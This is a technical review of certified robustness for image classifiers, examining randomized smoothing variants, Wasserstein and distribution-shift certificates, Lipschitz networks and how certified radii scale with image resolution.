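Levine and Feizi defend against a 2019 attack by Wong, Schmidt and Kolter that moves intensity around an image. They scale each image's pixel values to add up to 1, so moving 1% of the intensity by one pixel is an attack of Wasserstein size 0.01.

If distance on the grid counts horizontal and vertical steps, any movement of mass breaks down into steps between neighbouring pixels. A flow plan δ lists the net amount that crosses each border. Suppose a row of three pixels changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). A flow of 0.1 crosses each of the two borders, and the flows add up to 0.2, the cost of moving 0.1 by two pixels. In a two-dimensional image, mass can also travel round a loop and leave the picture unchanged, so many flow plans produce the same result. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest ℓ1 norm among them:

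W(x, x′) = min ‖δ‖₁, over all flow plans δ that turn x into x′.

An attack on the image thus becomes an ℓ1 shift in the space of flows. Levine and Feizi add independent Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, to every flow. If the noise has standard deviation σ, an ℓ1 shift of ρ changes its density at any point by a factor of at most exp(√2ρ/σ). They certify the answer as long as

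p_A ≥ exp(2√2ρ/σ) · (1 − p_A),

which at p_A = 0.99 gives a radius of 1.62σ. The attack of Wong and colleagues measures distance on the grid in a straight line, so they divide their radii by another √2.

The published condition is stricter than necessary. The losing labels start with a combined share of 1 − p_A, and the shift can multiply that share by at most exp(√2ρ/σ), so the winning label keeps its majority as long as (1 − p_A)exp(√2ρ/σ) is below one half. At p_A = 0.99, this allows a radius of up to 2.77σ, about 70% larger than the published one.

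On MNIST, Levine and Feizi compared noise on the flows with plain Laplace noise on the pixels by median certified radius, the largest radius at which at least half the test images have a certificate for the correct class. Flow noise reached 0.0132 at its best noise level, and pixel noise reached 0.0062. Part of the gap is the factor of √2 lost in converting the ordinary ℓ1 certificate into a Wasserstein one. The rest comes from the base classifier, which is more accurate under flow noise. At σ = 0.01, it labelled 95.0% of images correctly under flow noise and 89.3% under pixel noise.

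The paper explains this with a square patch of k by k pixels whose total brightness matters to the classifier. Independent pixel noise adds a variance of k²σ² to that total. Flow noise inside the patch cancels because whatever one pixel loses, its neighbour gains. Only flows across the patch's edge change the total, and they add a variance of 4kσ².

On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was 0.000223, about 59 times smaller than on MNIST. The two datasets have grids of nearly the same size, 32 by 32 and 28 by 28, so grid size is unlikely to explain the drop. The number of samples also limits some of the medians. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the method cannot certify a radius above 2.03σ, and the MNIST median at σ = 0.005 reached that limit, at 0.0101.

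The guarantee does not cover movement of intensity between colour channels, and it covers faint pixel noise only in very small amounts. If an attack raises and lowers the colour values of an image with average brightness one half by 8 levels in a checkerboard pattern, it moves about 3% of the mass by one pixel. The resulting Wasserstein distance of 0.031 is 140 times the median radius on CIFAR-10.

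### What happens when the pixel grid is refined

Flow space has more dimensions than pixel space, since an image with n rows and m columns has n·m pixels but almost 2n·m borders between them. Levine and Feizi deal with high dimension by moving to the ℓ1 norm, for which the impossibility theorems set no limit that shrinks as dimension grows. The certified radius for a given σ and p_A is then the same for every image size, and dimension can affect it only through the amount of noise that the classifier tolerates.

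Levine and Feizi did not vary the resolution, but a simple model suggests how it would affect the certified radius. In this model, each pixel becomes a block of k by k smaller pixels that share its mass equally, and the classifier adds up each block before doing anything else. Flow noise inside a block cancels. Along each side of the block, k independent flows add up to noise of standard deviation σ√k. To keep the classifier's noise the same as before, the defender has to divide σ by √k, and the certified radius in pixel steps falls by the same factor.

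Each step is also k times shorter relative to the image, so the radius measured in image widths falls by a factor of k^1.5 in total. That factor is 18.5 when a 32 by 32 image becomes 224 by 224. The radius therefore still shrinks with flow noise, but more slowly than with pixel noise, where the factor is k², or 49.

Some of this loss is real for the classifier in the model, because on the finer grid an attacker can push mass across a block's border with a step only 1/k as long. A classifier that blended neighbouring blocks smoothly would be harder to fool this way, and noise that varied smoothly across the image might allow a better certificate. Levine and Feizi's independent noise does not exploit either possibility.

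### Accuracy when the whole population shifts

Wasserstein distance can also compare two populations of images. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much accuracy a model can lose when its inputs come from a changed population. The average distance that images have to move to turn the first population into the second is ε, and every image keeps its true label. The model adds one random draw of noise to each input and classifies the result, without taking a vote over several draws.

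The proof by Kumar and colleagues pairs each original image with its changed version. If the two are a distance t apart, the chance of a correct answer can differ by at most the TV between the noise distributions around them. The proof bounds this TV by a concave function ψ(t). Because ψ is concave, its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance, so accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε). This bound holds even if an attacker leaves difficult images unchanged and uses the whole perturbation budget on easy ones.

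For Gaussian pixel noise and ℓ2 distance, ψ(ε) is the TV formula from the Gaussian certificate, 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. The formula does not contain d, but ε depends on d when a change affects the whole picture. If σ = 0.5 and every colour value changes by one intensity level, the change has ℓ2 length 0.22 in a 32 by 32 image, and accuracy falls by at most 17 percentage points. In a 224 by 224 image, the length is 1.52 and the upper bound on the loss is 87 points.

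In terms of the ℓ∞ size r, the same function is 2Φ(r√d/2σ) − 1, so it rises √d times as steeply. Using a different noise distribution cannot change that rate. Because ψ is an upper bound on the TV distance between the noise and its shifted copy, the theorem of Blum and colleagues applies directly, and the noise must grow as √d to keep ψ small for ℓ∞ shifts.

The result is quite different when the noise changes only a few settings of the image. Kumar and colleagues define a colour shift by three parameters, which multiply the red, green and blue channels by powers of two before the image is rescaled to a maximum value of one. Doubling red and halving green is a shift of length 1.41, whatever the number of pixels. With σ = 10 in this three-dimensional space, a level they use in one comparison, the shift lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 points at any resolution.

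Such strong noise removes most of the colour information. A parameter of 10 multiplies a channel by 1,024, so after rescaling one channel is usually much larger than the others. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues went further and gave the model only one channel, chosen at random and scaled to a maximum of one. Colour shifts cannot change this input, so ψ is zero, and they certified an accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. For hue, they rotated each image's hues by a random angle from the full circle, which also makes ψ zero, and certified an accuracy of 87.9%.

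For changes in brightness and saturation, the method draws two parameters uniformly between 0 and a, and a shift of average ℓ1 size ε lowers accuracy by at most ε/a. With a = 12, a shift of size 1 lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points. The published version, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), reports similar trends on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

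These guarantees don't depend on resolution because they cover almost none of the changes an attacker could make to the pixels. The distance between two images is infinite unless one is an exact transformation of the other. A shadow over half the picture, or one altered pixel, puts an image outside the certificate for colour shifts. The average distance is finite only if almost every image in the new population is an exact transformation of one in the old. Real changes in lighting would meet that condition only roughly. The certified number is also an average, so it doesn't show which images are safe.

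### Certificates from distributionally robust optimization

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization addresses the same kind of population shift without adding noise. It concerns the highest average loss a model can have on any population within Wasserstein distance ε of the training sample. The usual certificate uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most the loss can rise per unit of distance, to show that this loss is at most the average training loss plus Lε.

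Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, points out that bounds based on a global Lipschitz constant are often conservative and fail for losses with no finite constant. Gradient-based estimates don't need a global constant, but they are accurate only as ε approaches zero, and the true risk can exceed them. Chu instead starts with the largest increase in loss available within distance t of any training example, as a function of t. The certificate is the value at ε of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above this function.

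Suppose no image is misclassified when moved by less than 2, but the error can jump from 0 to 1 at distance 2. This jump has no finite Lipschitz constant. The lowest concave curve above it is a straight line from 0 at ε = 0 to 1 at ε = 2, so it gives an error of one half at ε = 1. An attacker can achieve this error by moving half the images by 2 and leaving the rest alone, which is an average move of 1.

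The proof is essentially that of Kumar and colleagues, who also bound each pair of points by a concave function and then average. Their function comes from the noise and holds for any network. Chu's depends on how the loss behaves around the training data, which the defender must bound by analysing the network. For deep networks, Chu uses a looser quantity, the adversarial score, which can be computed layer by layer. In the example of the jump, the defender would need to know that no error lies within distance 2. If that radius came from randomized smoothing, the population certificate would depend on d in the same way as the radius.

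A Lipschitz certificate can depend on the dimension d through the choice of norm. If the loss is linear in the pixels with weights w, its Lipschitz constant L is the ℓ2 norm of w for ℓ2 changes and the ℓ1 norm of w for ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm, but it need not grow with resolution. For example, a model that averages all the pixels gives each a weight of 1/d, so the ℓ1 norm is always 1. No theorem about noise imposes a factor of √d here, but it is difficult to prove that L is small for a deep network.

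Dimension matters again, and much more, if the guarantee has to cover the true population as well as the training sample, because the budget ε must then be large enough for the Wasserstein ball around the sample to contain that population. Chu gives a required budget of order N^(−1/n) for N examples, where n appears to be the dimension of the data. With n = 3,072, going from one training image to 50,000 would reduce N^(−1/n) by less than half a percent. It would shrink faster if images lay close to a set of much lower dimension. Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating only the accuracy of a finished model on fresh examples, because the sampling error of that estimate does not depend on d.

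A bound on the loss may also give little information about the labels. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that ranking models by worst-case loss matches ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss counts errors, up to a positive multiple and a label-dependent offset. With cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, a model with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case loss than one whose robust accuracy is near zero.

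### Splitting the image in two

The remaining methods keep ℓ2 perturbations of the image but change where the smoothing takes place. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* divides each image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. The pixels on one diagonal of every block form one sub-image and those on the other diagonal form a second, so each sub-image has half the coordinates. Separate classifiers label the two sub-images under Gaussian noise, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest total probability. The method relies on neighbouring pixels being similar enough that half of them are sufficient to recognise the image.

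Let p₁ and p₂ be the winner's probabilities on the two sub-images, and suppose there are two classes. A perturbation with lengths a and b on the two halves leaves the winner with at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − a/σ) on the first and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − b/σ) on the second. These add up to more than 1 as long as

a + b < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The total length of the perturbation is √(a² + b²), which for a given a + b is smallest when a = b. The certified radius is therefore

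R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If p₁ and p₂ both equal p_A, this is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p_A), about 41% more than the ordinary Gaussian radius.

The gain has a simpler explanation than the paper's, which attributes it to smoothing in fewer dimensions. The two sub-images together contain every pixel, and every pixel receives noise, so an ordinary smoothed classifier that adds noise to the whole image and then looks at one of the two halves, chosen at random, would give the same vote. A certificate for that classifier from p_A alone would give σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The additional factor of √2 comes from knowing that each half of the vote depends on only half of the pixels. Under the second view, a certificate should use this kind of information about the classifier, and the defender has it without sampling because they built the classifier that way.

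The paper also applies the bound of Wu and colleagues to each sub-image, which gives an upper bound on the radius of order 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the dimensions of the two sub-images. If both are d/2, the sum is 2√2/√d, which falls at the same rate as 1/√d. As with the original bound, most of the apparent decline comes from holding the total length of the noise fixed, which the paper's plot of the two bounds does by setting σ = 1/√d. With a constant σ, the bounds level off as d grows, at about 5σ for ordinary smoothing and 7.1σ for the split. An ℓ∞ guarantee still requires dividing by √d in both cases.

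The table shows the percentage of images certified at four ℓ2 radii, with ordinary smoothing first and the split method second. Ordinary smoothing used σ = 0.25 or 0.50, and the split method used σ = 0.18 or 0.36, so the two would certify about the same radius at equal p_A. Each figure is the better result from the method's two noise levels.

| Dataset and training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
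|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 76.2 → 83.4 | 42.4 → 50.2 | 22.2 → 24.7 | 9.9 → 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 75.5 → 77.8 | 57.2 → 59.2 | 36.3 → 37.2 | 25.0 → 26.7 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 67.0 → 70.6 | 48.4 → 52.0 | 38.0 → 38.4 | 28.4 → 25.4 |
| ImageNet, consistency | 64.8 → 69.2 | 54.0 → 58.4 | 42.2 → 44.1 | 35.0 → 35.2 |

The split method does better in all but one of these comparisons, mostly by a few points. At a radius of 0.5, the average gain is 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on ImageNet, so there is no sign that the method helps more on larger images. The ImageNet figures come from only 500 images, so they could be off by a point or two.

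The paper reports larger gains, of up to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet at the same radius, when a diffusion model removes noise before classification. These figures are harder to accept as certificates because the proof requires each classifier to see only its own sub-image. To improve denoising, the method recombines the two noisy sub-images and cleans them together, so the label for one can depend on pixels in the other. The paper justifies this by assuming that an adversarial perturbation aimed at the classifier has little influence on the diffusion model, but a certificate has to hold for attacks aimed at both.

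Splitting the image further, into k sub-images with p_A = 0.99 on each, gives a radius of √k·σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by the same argument. Dividing a 224 by 224 image into 49 sub-images of 32 by 32 would increase the ℓ2 radius sevenfold, enough for the ℓ∞ radius to match that of a 32 by 32 image. But this works only if one pixel in 49 is enough to recognise the picture under the same noise, and then ordinary smoothing can also exploit the redundancy by using a larger σ.

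### Projecting before adding noise

In 2023, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi proposed projected randomized smoothing, which does reduce the dimension. It first projects the image onto a space with fewer coordinates and adds the noise there. For a linear projection P onto k perpendicular directions, the Gaussian certificate covers every perturbation δ with

‖Pδ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The projection removes any part of δ perpendicular to the k directions, so the certificate covers that part at any size. The certified region is a cylinder that contains the usual ball and extends without limit in the other d − k directions.

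For most perturbations this is a great improvement. If each colour value moves up or down by r at random, the projected length is about r√k, regardless of d. With k = 100, that is 10r, compared with 388r for the full perturbation in a 224 by 224 image. But an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. If one of the k directions represents overall brightness, raising every colour value by r gives a projected length of r√d. For a fixed σ, the guarantee against all ℓ∞ perturbations therefore still shrinks as 1/√d.

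*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* states that projected smoothing gives a better lower bound on certified volume. Volume is a poor guide to safety in high dimensions. Increasing the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion, and lengthening a cylinder can increase its volume enormously without moving its nearest boundary any farther from the input.

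Projected smoothing also assumes that the chosen directions contain the information needed to tell the classes apart. Two images that differ only in the discarded directions always receive the same label, even if a person would say they show different things.

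## Whether certified radii shrink as image resolution grows

Averaging neighbouring pixels is also a projection, since it keeps the coarse picture and discards the fine detail. Averaging lets a classifier tolerate far more noise in a large image than in a small one, so higher resolution may not make certification harder, depending on what stays the same as the image grows.

### Three things that can stay fixed

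A 32 by 32 colour image with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 and a p_A of 0.99 has a certified radius of 1.16 in ℓ2 and 0.021 in ℓ∞, or about 5.4 intensity levels. For the same image at 224 by 224, √d is seven times as large. If p_A is still 0.99, the radii at this resolution depend on how the defender chooses the noise.

| What stays fixed | σ at 224 by 224 | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ∞ radius in levels |
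|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise per pixel | 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.0030 | 0.76 |
| Total length of the noise | 0.071 | 0.17 | 0.00043 | 0.11 |
| Visible image content | 3.5 | 8.14 | 0.021 | 5.4 |

If the noise per pixel stays the same as resolution grows, the certified ℓ2 radius does not change and the ℓ∞ radius shrinks by a factor of seven, which is the usual form of the curse of dimensionality. Keeping the total length of the noise vector fixed instead shrinks even the ℓ2 radius, as in the bound of Wu and colleagues, but only because it makes the noise needlessly weak.

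The last row keeps the visibility of the picture through the noise the same when both images are viewed at the same coarse scale. The ℓ∞ radius then doesn't shrink, but this helps only if a classifier can still reach a p_A of 0.99 when the noise is 3.5 times the full brightness range.

### Why a larger image can tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues anticipated the objection that a fixed ℓ2 radius means less for a large image, and replied that large images allow a larger σ. As an example, they add noise with σ = 0.5 to a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels. The bird is easy to recognise in the larger noisy image but not in the smaller one.

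They also prove a version of this claim. From any smoothed classifier for small images, they build one for images twice as wide and high. The new base classifier averages each block of 2 by 2 pixels and passes the result to the old base classifier. The average of four independent noise draws has half the standard deviation of a single draw, so the large image can receive noise with twice the standard deviation while the old base classifier receives the same amount as before. Both smoothed classifiers return the same label with the same p_A, and the certified ℓ2 radius is twice as large for the large images.

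The last row of the table applies the same argument to a sevenfold enlargement. It is a calculation, not an experiment:

1. Replace each pixel of the 32 by 32 image with a block of 7 by 7 identical pixels.
2. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 3.5 to the enlarged image.
3. Average each block. The mean of 49 independent draws has a standard deviation of 3.5/7 = 0.5, so the small base classifier receives exactly the kind of input it received before, and p_A is still 0.99.
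4. Compute the ℓ2 radius, 2.33 × 3.5 = 8.14, and divide it by 388 to get an ℓ∞ radius of 0.021.

The size of the perturbation an attacker needs changes in the same way. The smallest perturbation that raises a block's average by r adds r to each of its 49 pixels. Its ℓ2 norm is seven times that of changing the single original pixel by r, but its ℓ∞ norm is still r.

Against ℓ∞ attacks, the theorem of Blum and colleagues requires the noise per pixel to grow as √d, as it does in this example. Noise of 3.5 drowns out any single pixel but not the picture, because 49 pixels now carry the information that one pixel carried before. Blum and colleagues conclude that in large enough images the noise must drown out the useful information and make the smoothed classifier trivial. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion follows only if the tolerable noise grows more slowly than √d.

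The remark about larger images is compatible with the later bounds for p above 2, although *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) contrasts them in a way that makes them seem to conflict. The ℓ2 radius can grow as √d, and dividing it by √d then gives a constant ℓ∞ radius.

The construction works on real photographs as well as enlarged copies, because a classifier can shrink a sharp image first. With Gaussian noise, the certified ℓ∞ accuracy at 224 pixels can therefore be at least as high as for the same photographs shrunk to 32 pixels. It is an open question whether the extra detail in the larger version can raise that accuracy.

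### The same enlargement with cube noise

Uniform cube noise with the same variance has a half-width of 0.87 for the small image and 6.1 for the large one. Kumar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that, at a given σ, the shape of the noise has almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy, so keeping p_A at 0.99 is reasonable.

The ℓ∞ radius for cube noise is proportional to the half-width divided by d. The enlargement multiplies the half-width by 7 and d by 49, so the radius falls sevenfold, from 0.00038 to 0.000054. To keep the radius constant, the defender would need 49 times the noise, but averaging 49 pixels offsets only a sevenfold increase.

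The smoothed classifier itself is probably not much more fragile than the Gaussian one. The average of 49 uniform draws is very close to Gaussian, so the small base classifier receives nearly the same noise in both cases. A certificate that used f's dependence on block averages alone should therefore come close to the Gaussian radius. In this example, most of the shrinkage comes from using only p_A, consistent with the second view.

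### When the label depends on a small detail

Suppose two classes differ only in a mark of 3 by 3 pixels, where every colour value differs by 0.5. The mark covers 27 colour values, so two otherwise identical images are 0.5 × √27 ≈ 2.6 apart in ℓ2. If a classifier labels both correctly, their certified balls cannot overlap, so at least one has a radius of at most 1.3. If p_A is 0.99 for both, σ can be no more than about 0.56. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels doesn't help, because it blurs most of the mark away.

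This limit of 1.3 doesn't depend on the size of the surrounding image. Dividing it by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of at most 6.0 levels in a 32 by 32 image and 0.85 levels in a 224 by 224 image. But an attacker has to change the mark by about 64 levels before it looks equally like both classes, so a classifier that examined only the mark could withstand any smaller ℓ∞ attack at either image size. The shrinkage here is a weakness of certifying through ℓ2, and the theorem of Blum and colleagues rules out a much better noise distribution unless the defender knows in advance where the mark will be.

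The number of pixels that help distinguish the classes matters more than how fine the detail is. Stripes one pixel wide across the whole image would vanish under block averaging, but a classifier built to look for them could combine evidence from every pixel and so tolerate noise that grows as √d.

### Certified accuracy on small and large images

A direct test would train networks on the same photographs at several resolutions and measure how much noise each network tolerates. No one seems to have published such an experiment on full-size photographs. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which adds pixels but no detail. Kumar and colleagues shrank them to 16 and 8 pixels a side and found that classification failed on the small images at noise levels where it still worked on the larger ones. This agrees with the hummingbird example, though an image 8 pixels wide has lost much of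 its content even without noise.

The remaining evidence comes from comparisons between datasets. The table gives the percentage of test images that Cohen and colleagues' classifiers labelled correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least the stated size.

| Dataset | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
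| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 |

The zeros reflect the sampling limit of 3.8σ, which is 0.95 when σ = 0.25. A summary table in the original paper mistakenly lists σ = 0.5 as certifying 19% of ImageNet images at a radius of 2.0. With 100,000 samples, σ = 0.5 cannot certify any radius beyond 1.9, and the detailed results list the 19% under σ = 1.0. Standard smoothing results in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) are close to the ImageNet figures. At σ = 0.25, they are 67.2% at radius 0, 50.3% at 0.5, and 38.9% at 0.75.

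Certified accuracy falls more slowly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 as the radius grows, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. At σ = 0.5, 65% of correctly classified ImageNet images have a certified radius of at least 1.0, compared with 33% on CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that larger images keep more of their content under the same noise.

However, the advantage is much smaller than expected from block averaging. If ImageNet labels depended only on what is visible at 32 by 32 pixels, noise of σ = 1.0 would be no worse than noise of σ = 0.14 in images reduced to that size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is still 83% at σ = 0.12, but ImageNet accuracy falls from 67% to 44% as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.0. The networks probably rely on finer detail, which the noise destroys, though they may also have failed to learn the best way to average.

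Li and colleagues found similar p_A values on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. This raises the same doubt, since p_A should have been higher for the larger images if size alone mattered. ImageNet has more classes, though, which may have hidden part of the difference.

Measured in ℓ∞, certified robustness is worse on the larger images. Guaranteeing robustness to a change of about one intensity level per pixel requires an ℓ2 radius of roughly 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet. The highest certified accuracy at those radii in the full results is 61% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet, which is 79% and 51% of the same smoothed classifiers' accuracy at radius 0.

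Cohen and colleagues also attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, and some attacks succeeded at about one and a half times the certified radius. For those images, a better certificate could have increased the radius by at most about half. The experiment used a single resolution, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the true and certified radius widens as images grow.

### Newer training methods and diffusion denoisers

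Later smoothing methods have raised these figures moderately. Ordinary smoothing with consistency training certifies 35% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5. The 2019 classifiers reached that share at a radius of about 1.1 (interpolated from the table), so the radius grew by about a third. Splitting the image adds little at these radii, and the 2025 method of Sun and colleagues improves on earlier input-dependent smoothing by less than a fifth.

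Many recent systems put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, credit these denoisers with further gains for smoothing. Unlike in the split method, the certificate stays valid, because the denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier f.

Like block averaging, a denoiser uses the redundancy among neighbouring pixels, but it can also keep an edge sharp where the surrounding picture makes the edge likely. Better denoising could therefore let σ rise further with resolution. However, a denoiser cannot recover a small mark that the noise has made indistinguishable from another, and the ℓ2 distance between the images containing the two marks still limits the radius.

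### Certificates from networks that need no noise

A Lipschitz constant can also certify a single image without noise. Suppose the sign of a score f(x) decides between two classes, and f has Lipschitz constant K in ℓ2. An attacker then has to move the image by at least |f(x)|/K to change the label, so |f(x)|/K is a certified radius. Computing it takes one pass through the network and involves no sampling error.

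Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but usually very loose bound on K. Hu and colleagues keep the bound tight by building LipNeXt from operations that never increase distances. Most are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. To combine information from different places, the network shifts some of its channels by one pixel. They prove that if the image wraps around at its edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve all distances are such shifts, with or without a change of sign.

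On CIFAR-10, a model with 512 million parameters, trained with additional images from a diffusion model, labels 92.7% of test images correctly. It certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 0.42. These results are strong compared with early smoothing, which certified 61% at 0.25 and 43% at 0.5.

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for two radii. The two-billion-parameter versions certify 41.2% of images at radius 0.14 and 22.4% at radius 1.0. They report a lead of 3 points at 0.14, although an earlier network trained with generated images had already reached 40.7%. At 1.0, their result is 8 points above the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison, but smoothing had reached 37% at that radius in 2019.

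Larger models continued to help on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, where widening a 32-layer network fourfold raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain.

Hu and colleagues do not state the size of their ImageNet images, which makes their radii hard to interpret in ℓ∞ terms. The enlargement argument also applies to these networks. Summing a block of 49 pixels and dividing by 7 has Lipschitz constant 1, and when the pixels are identical, the result is seven times their common value. A network for small images can therefore be turned into one for enlarged images with the same Lipschitz constant and seven times the margin. Its ℓ2 radius grows sevenfold and its ℓ∞ radius stays the same, just as with Gaussian smoothing. The theorems about noise don't apply here, so the effect comes entirely from the geometry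 of the two norms.

### What the radii amount to at 224 pixels

If an attacker spreads a perturbation of ℓ2 length R evenly over an image, each colour value changes by R/√d, the largest average change possible at that length. The table converts several radii into intensity levels and gives an ImageNet result for each.

| ℓ2 radius | Average change, 32 by 32 | Average change, 224 by 224 | Certified ImageNet accuracy |
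|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.65 levels | 0.09 levels | 41.2% (LipNeXt) |
| 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.33 levels | 58.4% (split smoothing) |
| 1.0 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels | 44.1% (split smoothing) |
| 2.0 | 9.2 levels | 1.3 levels | 22.6% (double sampling) |
| 3.0 | 13.8 levels | 2.0 levels | 12% (Cohen and colleagues) |

These radii mean more against an attacker who changes only a few pixels. But the standard attack, which changes every colour value by 8 levels, has a length of 12.2 at 224 pixels, four times the largest radius in the table. Certifying against this attack is easier at 32 pixels, where the required radius is 1.74, but it is still hard. Even with consistency training, smoothing certifies only about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.5.

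### The cost of sampling

Increasing the certified radius without increasing σ requires many more noisy copies of the image. If every copy receives the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ at the usual error rate of 0.001 takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. At the speed Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet, 24 million copies would take more than seven hours for one image. A defender who wants a much larger radius therefore has to raise σ, so the achievable radius depends on how much noise the image can tolerate.

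Testing is also slow. At 110 seconds per image, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take about 64 days on one graphics card, which helps explain why Cohen and colleagues used only 500. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies. The classifier was right on 65% of images and declined to answer on 12%.

Hu and colleagues argue that the remaining chance of a false certificate, usually 0.1%, makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second claim is overstated, because with 100,000 samples, cutting that chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the largest possible radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

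In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say randomized smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 network passes per input, and they try to avoid most of them. Their method runs the network once and uses its slope at the clean image to estimate how noise would change the scores. It then samples from a simple distribution over the label probabilities, which takes almost no time. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices.

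The result looks more like an estimate, though they describe it as a formal guarantee. The slope gives a good approximation only for small noise. For a 224×224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, which is half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the simple distribution, but not the error from using that distribution in place of the network's real behaviour.

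### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

A larger certified radius does not necessarily make a deployed classifier safer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". A certificate does not show that the label is right or that the image is untampered. If an attacker has already pushed an image far enough into the wrong class, the smoothed classifier can certify that class.

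For example, a classifier that returns the same label for every input with probability 0.75 certifies every input but is useless. Published experiments avoid this problem by counting only images with a known correct label, but a deployed system has no such labels.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where it is pointless to search, and recommend that only trusted users see them. They also point out that ℓp guarantees are unlikely to cover rotations and other geometric changes. In their view, the only reliable information a user can act on is that an input has no certificate, though even that is doubtful because an uncertified input may be safe.

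They accept that a certificate protects the answer if the attacker's perturbation is known to be smaller than the certified radius, because the label of the received image must then match the label of the original, whether or not that label is correct. This condition is hard to meet in practice at high resolution. At 224 pixels, an attacker who changes each colour value by only 3 levels moves the image by about 4.6, which is farther than any radius in the table, and so may reach a region where the classifier certifies the wrong answer.
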